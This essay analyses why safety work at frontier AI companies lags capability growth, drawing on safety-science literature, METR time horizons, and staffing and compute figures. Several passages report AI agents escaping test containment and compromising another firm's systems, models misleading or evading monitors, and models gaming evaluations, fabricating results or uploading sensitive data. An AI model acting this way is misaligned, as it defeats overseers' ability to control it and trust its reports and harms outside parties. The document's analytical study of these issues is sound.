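# Why safety work lags behind capability growth in AI companies

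## What safety capability is and what could hold it back

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They try to make each new model more capable, for example by enabling it to write longer programs or work for hours without a person stepping in. They also try to prevent harm from people misusing the models or from the models behaving in ways nobody wanted. Many people who study these companies think safety work has fallen behind. For example, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that development and deployment have outpaced the creation of institutions to ensure that AI works safely.

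The usual explanations for the lag are problems inside the company: too few safety staff, poor tools, missing skills and bad procedures. All are plausible, but almost any organisation that has fallen behind on something has a bit of each, so finding them in an AI company doesn't show that they caused the lag.

### The work and who does it

Safety work starts with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it will help a user who asks how to make a weapon. Researchers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and stay within its instructions, and much of this work is called alignment. Monitoring means checking a model's activity for signs of trouble, usually with the help of automated systems. Security staff keep outsiders from stealing the model. They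 also keep the model within the computers and permissions they have set for it, which is called containment. When something goes wrong, incident response means stopping it, finding out how it happened and fixing the weakness that allowed it. Someone also has to decide, based on all this evidence, whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

Such decisions now also affect training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

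Many of the companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they intend to decide. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capability. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit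 Trust, an outside body that elects part of the company's board, has had the power since April 2026 to request such a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

It is harder to identify who does the daily safety work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Under either description, the size of "the safety team" is an unreliable measure of safety work because the team's boundaries change. Outside evaluators also do some of the testing, but Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence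 the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

### Capability belongs to the organisation

Safety capability is the people, tools, knowledge and procedures that let an organisation find, prevent, contain and correct dangerous behaviour in its AI systems. Capability growth is the increase in what the models can do. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The lag is the gap between the safety capability a company has and what its current and next models require. A company could double its safety staff and still fall further behind if its next model needed four times as much checking.

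Organisational psychology has a similar term. *Dynamic safety capability* (Cordery and Griffin, 2015) uses its title phrase for an organisation's capacity to change its core safety systems before an accident forces it to. The paper divides this capacity into sensing what is coming, seizing on it by integrating complex information, and transforming the safety system. The emphasis on change suits AI companies because safeguards that were adequate for last year's model may be useless for this year's.

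Safety capability is different from the safety of one model. A model may behave perfectly while the company that built it has no way of noticing if the next one does not. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and not of any single part. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, which was expected. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its engineers had intended, and shut down the engines. The craft crashed although every part had worked to specification. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a simpler example, in which examining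 a valve can show whether the valve is reliable but not whether the plant is safe.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy). They argue that AI developers treat benchmark scores for "safety" or "alignment" as evidence of safety, when such scores describe only a component. From disasters such as Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they draw six lessons that they think the AI field has not learned: organisations misjudge risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a hurry, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility down to whoever operates the machine. An example of the last is blaming a nurse for not catching a medical chatbot's wrong drug recommendation.

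They also reject talk of risk "from AI" as such, but this goes too far, because an AI agent, unlike a valve, can look for ways out of the system that contains it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report of an episode in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their containment by chaining software exploits together and compromised another company's live systems. The agents' behaviour was itself a hazard. But the company's containment also failed, so testing the model alone would have covered only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to assess whole companies, because even a model that is never released can cause harm.

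### Four explanations and two rivals

An organisational explanation is that something inside the company causes the lag. Four such explanations are common, and older industries have clearer examples of them than AI does.

Resourcing means staff, money and, in AI, computing power. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. The company enlarged its trading staff and cut its property inspectors. The remaining inspectors lacked time to rate risks properly and signed up bad properties. More fires and explosions followed, but the trading profits more than covered the losses.

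Tooling means the software and instruments people use for safety work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour all keep changing. Without automatic monitoring, even a company with many skilled auditors would be relying on findings about a system that had since changed.

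Training in this list means training people, not models. Perrow's example is the petrochemical industry, where plants gave their riskiest maintenance work to contractors whose employees were inexperienced and poorly trained. Accidents rose, but the industry's safety statistics excluded deaths among these workers.

Process covers the rules and habits that turn information into decisions. Kroll and colleagues recount how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department had the staff and the tool to find the problem, but it responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

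Two explanations compete with the organisational ones. The first is that competitors, investors and governments set a pace that no single company can refuse. Inside the company, this becomes production pressure, meaning pressure to ship, grow or meet a date that competes with safety work for time and attention. Production pressure can lead to a capability trap, in which staff meet short-term demands by cutting the investment that maintains their own abilities. Outside pressure is compatible with the organisational explanations and may underlie them, as the case of the reinsurer suggests, which lost its inspectors because trading paid better. The second explanation is that the necessary safety methods do not exist, so even a perfectly run company would lag, and reforming companies would not be enough to fix the problem.

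### Not doing what works, and not knowing what works

That last possibility calls for a distinction with a long history in medicine. In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility*, Gorovitz and MacIntyre (1975) described a view of error they found among both scientists and doctors. On this view, if a prescribed drug has terrible side effects, either pharmacologists did not yet know enough or the physician failed to act on the best knowledge available. The surgeon Atul Gawande later popularised the contrast between ignorance and ineptitude in *The checklist manifesto*, which The Week excerpted. His example of ignorance is heart attacks that nobody has learned to stop, while ineptitude means misapplying knowledge that exists.

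An AI company has an execution shortfall when a safety measure that is known to work is missing, late or badly applied, for example when the company monitors some of its models but forgets to connect the monitor to others. It has a knowledge shortfall when nobody yet has a reliable method for solving a safety problem, such as how to get trustworthy test results from a model that can tell when it is being tested. More staff or firmer procedures can fix the forgotten connection fairly directly, but they can help with the testing problem only through research, which may not succeed.

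Gorovitz and MacIntyre did not think the two-way split was exhaustive. General laws are enough to predict things that behave uniformly, such as ice cubes. But each hurricane has its own history and interacts with surroundings that nobody fully knows, so even a forecaster who has all the relevant laws and makes no mistake will sometimes be wrong. They thought the same was true of higher primates, and therefore of patients. It is probably also true of a newly trained model that interacts with other software and millions of users. A company can apply the best general method correctly and still be surprised, so a surprise does not prove that somebody was negligent or that the science was missing.

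A knowledge shortfall becomes an execution shortfall once someone publishes a method that works and the company still doesn't use it. A company that gives its safety research too few resources may also be prolonging its own knowledge shortfall.

### What older research offers

Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that in some systems, small failures interact in unforeseeable ways, and the parts are so tightly connected that problems spread before anyone can stop them. He thought serious accidents in such systems were rare but inevitable, and that extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other high-reliability researchers responded by pointing to organisations that do dangerous work for years with very few disasters, such as air traffic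 control and aircraft carriers. They credited these records to technical expertise, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems and constant learning. They thought safety depends mostly on good management, whereas Perrow thought a system's design sets a limit that management cannot remove.

Leveson and colleagues think both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers went wrong. Perrow sorted whole industries into risky and less risky, although engineers can choose how complex and tightly linked a particular design will be. The high-reliability researchers had picked unusually favourable cases. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart. The aircraft carriers they studied were on peacetime exercises and could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. By La Porte's own account, these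 organisations had nearly complete technical knowledge and stable technology. AI companies have neither, which is a good reason not to assume that following the high-reliability list would make them safe. Perrow's pessimism also has limits, some of which he acknowledged. He held that most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are preventable failures of single components.

Other research examines how organisations drift towards disaster in small steps. Barkett and colleagues trace this work from Barry Turner, who showed how people overlook early warnings, through Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, to Sidney Dekker's work on drift under competitive pressure. Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" means the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because earlier breaches did no visible harm. Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies and name four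 mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, an internal division of labour that keeps safety information from decision-makers, and outside oversight that slowly loses its independence. Their boldest claim is that a company can complete every safety process it has and still fail. They base this on three famous disasters, which they acknowledge show how drift operates but not how often it ends badly.

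### What a good explanation must do

An explanation of the lag has to show why safety work fell behind while the same companies, hiring from the same pool of people and using the same kind of computers, rapidly made their models more capable. Hard problems and overly fast company growth affect capability research too, so citing them doesn't explain the lag without showing why they hurt safety work more.

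Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that management agrees in advance to tolerate. When a service exceeds its budget, delaying new features becomes acceptable. Executives can often override this rule, but a formal review follows. Software companies can therefore hold back a launch for the sake of reliability. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to leaders who committed early, in a field where downtime clearly hurts the business. This counts against the claim that such companies cannot follow disciplined processes, and it suggests asking what they gain from following them.

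The other requirement is to ask what would have changed if the alleged cause had been absent. Accident investigators often skip this. Perrow complains in *Accidents, Normal* that they find conditions A and B at the wrecked plant and blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident. Hindsight also shapes their judgment. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas, then came back and called it an accident waiting to happen. Researchers who study success make the same mistake in reverse when they choose organisations with good records and credit whatever practices they find there. Leveson and colleagues raise this objection, among others, against the high-reliability studies.

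Applied to the six accounts of the lag, the counterfactual question comes out as follows.

| Alleged cause | What should have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Resourcing | With more people, money or computing power and nothing else changed, the missing safeguard would have been ready in time |
| Tooling | The same staff, with better instruments, would have seen or stopped the problem |
| Training | Staff with the right skills would have used the existing tools and rules correctly |
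| Process | The same information would have reached someone who could act on it, and led to a different decision |
| Outside pressure | The same company, with less of a race to run, would have done the work |
| Missing methods | Nothing: even a patient, rich and well-run company would have failed |

Nobody can rerun a company's history with one cause removed. The closest substitutes are comparisons: one company before and after a change, two companies that differ mainly in the alleged cause, or a single company that applied a safeguard in one place and neglected it in another. The last kind is especially informative because if a safeguard already works in one part of a company, the lack of a method can't explain its absence elsewhere in that company.

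## Establishing the lag and its size

"Safety lags behind capability" can mean three different things. A company's safety capability may be too low for the models it already has (level), it may be improving more slowly than the models are (rate), or the company may not finish checking its next model before people start using it (readiness). Each can be true without the others. For example, a town whose dyke is a metre too low has a problem of level, even if builders are raising the dyke faster than the river is rising. If the dyke is high enough today but the river is rising faster than builders are raising the dyke, the town has a problem of rate, though it may stay dry for years. If the builders will finish in June and the flood comes in April, the town has a problem of readiness.

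The three claims need different evidence. Testing the claim about level means specifying what today's models require and checking whether the company provides it. One serious breach can show a shortfall, though a year without breaches doesn't rule one out. Testing the claim about rate means measuring both safety and capability on comparable scales at two or more dates. The claim about readiness requires only the date people start using a model and the date the company has enough evidence that its safeguards will hold. A company's internal records could establish both dates, but outsiders rarely see them.

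The claim about rate is the hardest to establish because safety and capability have no common unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. Safety researchers measure the hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard, or the share of tasks in which a model misbehaves, and neither converts into METR's hours. Capability also lacks a proper scale of its own, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. On a proper scale, one more unit always means the same amount, as one more degree Celsius does. A benchmark can usually rank two models, but it can't show how much better one is, because a small difference in score may reflect a huge difference in ability, or the reverse. Direct contests avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can test whether a given monitor catches a given model without a shared unit.

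### How fast capability is growing

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of capability growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little more than threefold growth a year. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

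Most of the tasks involve software. The November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgment, and results on these were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a similar pattern. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

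Designing evaluations is safety work, so if AI helps people write code more than it helps them devise good tests, it will probably speed up capability teams more than safety teams. This is a reason to expect safety work to progress more slowly than capability work, but it isn't a measurement showing that it does.

The horizons are rough estimates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled professionals who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks are also more self-contained than most real work. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an uncertainty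 range of 5 to 66 hours for one model.

Rule-breaking also makes capability harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had tested before. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered neither figure robust. Someone buying a programming tool would reasonably prefer the lower one, but it may be too low for safety purposes, because safeguards must also handle what a model can do by breaking rules.

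In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in real workplaces. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. With an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the figure upwards for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. He also thinks the gap is widening.

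AI agents are also improving quickly at real work, though from a lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's criticism therefore weakens claims about the size of the lag more than claims that models are improving quickly. It may also apply less to some of the most dangerous abilities. Breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks more than ordinary research does, because the attacker can usually tell whether the attempt worked.

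### What the UK's testers concluded

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems. Its directors described the risks they see in a letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November 2026, which the institute published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Judging by the passages in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they said without qualification that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", which is a claim about the level of safety. They were far more cautious about the rate of progress. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Because this is a forecast, it would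 be wrong to cite it as a measurement.

They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This doesn't show that the techniques will fail, but under a framework like OpenAI's, which holds back the most dangerous models until safeguards are adequate, the lack of evidence is itself a shortfall.

The institute's information is incomplete. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. But the institute does have some direct evidence on the rate of change. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

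### Whether the checks are ready in time

The clearest evidence of a lag concerns readiness. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in its framework. The company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. It released the model in early September. OpenAI had the model before it had the evidence it needed, but such a lag need not harm the public if companies wait every time.

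Employees may already be using a model to write code and run experiments before its public release. For some risks, the relevant deadline for safety checks is therefore the first internal use, and a company that completes them just before the public release is late.

The tests also become too easy as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and by February 2026 models were close to the limit of even an expanded set, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks. A frontier AI company could afford that, so the price alone doesn't explain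 the shortage of harder tests.

Faster development makes the timing worse. METR sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that their best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

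Safety work can fall behind even when it doesn't slow down. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and needs four months to check it, which leaves two months to spare. If it starts producing a model every three months and the checks still take four, it will be a month late with the first one and later with each model after that, unless it runs checks in parallel.

Anthropic's policy offers a way to measure the lag. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when its models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its internal AI development. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not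 work on the study, thinks it already has (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anyone who knew when Anthropic crossed the threshold and when it completed those protections could calculate the lag in weeks.

### What employees say

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had sometimes found it difficult or impossible to keep systems under control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns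 over unreleased AI models*. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The company had already delayed the first main stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In the replies these outlets quoted, neither company disputed the account of the tests.

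Such testimony is most useful where it describes events. An employee who watched a model mislead a monitor knows something that outsiders can't learn from a public benchmark. The testimony is much weaker evidence of how common such events are, or of how many colleagues agree. The two dozen sources aren't a representative sample, since worried people have more reason to call a reporter. The outlets that repeated the story all relied on Axios, so they don't independently confirm it. People in this field also influence one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes those who fear existential risks from AI as a small world in which many premises remain hotly contested.

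Insiders were already alarmed in 2024, so their alarm in 2026 can't by itself show that the lag has grown. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* covered a report commissioned by the US State Department that drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of leading AI companies. One unnamed employee thought their company's containment measures couldn't hold a future human-level AI. But the concerns have changed. The employee in 2024 was worried about a system that did not exist yet, while the Axios sources described tests of existing systems.

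Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. He also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His statement about the plan deserves more weight than his probability estimate, because he is in a good position to know whether a plan exists, and admitting that it doesn't is awkward for his employer. But that statement is about a future system, so it doesn't show that the safeguards on current products are inadequate.

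### What has improved, and how the choice of measure matters

Some safeguards have become much stronger. The best evidence is in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts tried to jailbreak models, which means tricking them into helping with requests they should refuse. For some kinds of malicious request, they needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. But the strength of safeguards varied between models, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Even the safeguards that had improved very fast were still too weak to keep out a determined expert.

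Companies are also putting more work into safety. OpenAI's records show that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase sped up after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July.

The choice of measure can easily create or hide a lag, as these two figures show. At METR's latest pace, time horizons grow about threefold in six months, so capability seems to be falling far behind safety when compared with the 40-fold rise in jailbreaking effort. But safety seems to be falling far behind if it is measured by the 77% rise in working time from January to September, since the same pace would increase time horizons nearly fivefold over those eight months. Neither comparison means much. The 40-fold figure compares two models on selected requests and doesn't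 show whether a model will misbehave on its own. The 77% figure measures effort, and a good new method could achieve more than doubling the staff would.

The rate of misbehavior can also fall while the total number of incidents rises. OpenAI found that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks taken from its employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would produce about 25 incidents. If a later model misbehaved half as often but did ten times as many tasks, it would produce about 125. Customers choosing a model might care most about the rate, but the staff who have to investigate each incident would have five times as much work.

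Good behaviour is also harder to confirm when monitoring gets worse. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better at avoiding monitoring. A fall in recorded misbehaviour may mean that the model behaves better, or that the monitor misses more. To tell which, a company can plant known examples of misbehaviour and check what share the monitor catches. If that share is falling, a better behaviour score is weak evidence that the model has become safer.

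## Testing the resourcing explanation: staff, money and computing power

The simplest explanation for the lag is that safety work gets too small a share of a company's people, money and computer chips. This can also explain why capability work hasn't fallen behind, since the two compete for the same resources. Chips used to test a safeguard aren't available to train the next model, and an engineer who joins the security team is no longer building products. If leaders give most of these resources to capability work, it will usually advance faster.

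The resourcing explanation holds only if safety work gets a small share of staff, money and computing power, and a larger share would have produced the missing safeguards. Public debate has mostly been about the size of the share, which can't settle the question alone because a small share may be enough. A hospital, for example, might spend well under 1% of its budget on soap and still have all the soap its staff need.

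### Counting safety staff

The best-known figure for safety staffing comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a March column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion. AI companies declined to give staff numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked full time on safety. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

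Glass.ai made the estimate by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. The count was generous in some ways, since it included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). But it could easily have missed anyone who doesn't describe their work online, and Olson acknowledges that it is rough and probably leaves some people out.

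OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that it builds safety into all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, because an engineer who keeps training runs cut off from the internet may work on an infrastructure team and not have "safety" in their job title. Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work in principle. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. One example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was key to making the early AI assistants. Counting everyone who works on that technique as safety staff would give a much larger share than counting none of them.

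Spreading safety work across teams also makes it hard to check how much is being done. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had distributed its work on catastrophic risks among several teams. A former employee told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that even from inside the company it was impossible to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had delivered or "who was working on it".

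For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked companies for the size of each technical safety team. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without sizes.

Total headcount is a poor denominator for the safety share, because each new salesperson lowers that share without taking anyone off safety work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Comparing safety researchers with capability researchers would be more informative, but Olson could not get any staff figures from the companies.

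A team's share of the workforce is also a poor guide to what it can achieve. In arguing that technology companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian projects, Olson mentions that roughly a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won DeepMind's chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize.

If safety staff matter, companies with more of them should do better, and there is weak evidence that they do. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic, which had almost a third of the people Glass.ai counted. The panel failed xAI and saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. However, leaders who care about safety will tend to hire more safety staff, write better rules and disclose more, all of which raise the grade. Even with that many staff, Anthropic got no higher than a D+ for its preparation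 for existential risks.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

Computing power offers a better test, because one company made a public promise about it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, moving its members elsewhere in the company.

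According to half a dozen sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

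Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was to be calculated, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it in the final year. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so one team's small allocation doesn't strictly prove a breach. But the company has not shown that other teams used the rest.

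The pledge was much smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power "secured to date". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could have fully kept the pledge by permanently setting aside a fifth of its July 2023 capacity. That amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year, about 2% after two years and, if growth continued at the same pace, under 1% by mid-2026.

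The episode is the closest thing to direct evidence that a lack of resources held back safety research. The team had experienced people and a research plan, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. More chips would probably have meant more research, but nobody knows whether that research would have worked. It also concerned future systems, so its absence can't explain weak safeguards on the products OpenAI was selling at the time.

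Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Sources also said that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. The shortage was real, but it followed from who had influence and what they wanted, so a large extra allocation of chips would have helped the team only until the next quarterly budget.

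### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety work. Most companies have disclosed less information than this, but the figure covers only one week, excludes the computing power used to serve customers, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus for its stock market listing gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on such spending were unclear, and that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive researchers and safety. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on computing, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic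 warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's safety budget can't be estimated by taking 6% of the $7.33 billion, because the two figures come from different years and the larger one includes the cost of running models for customers. But computing cost the company more than everything else combined, including staff, so a headcount misses much of what safety work could lack.

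The funds are also less limited than the prospectus suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, calculates from the public version of the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so a large part of that money may already be allocated.

After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing power those models use as they run. This 20% is a share of a much smaller amount than the 20% in the 2023 pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI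 did not say how much of its total computing it monitors. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no number.

OpenAI made the shift within weeks, which counts against the idea that it lacked the resources. It had previously limited this monitoring to the work it considered riskiest. The company had the computing power for wider coverage but chose to use it for other things until an accident changed its priorities.

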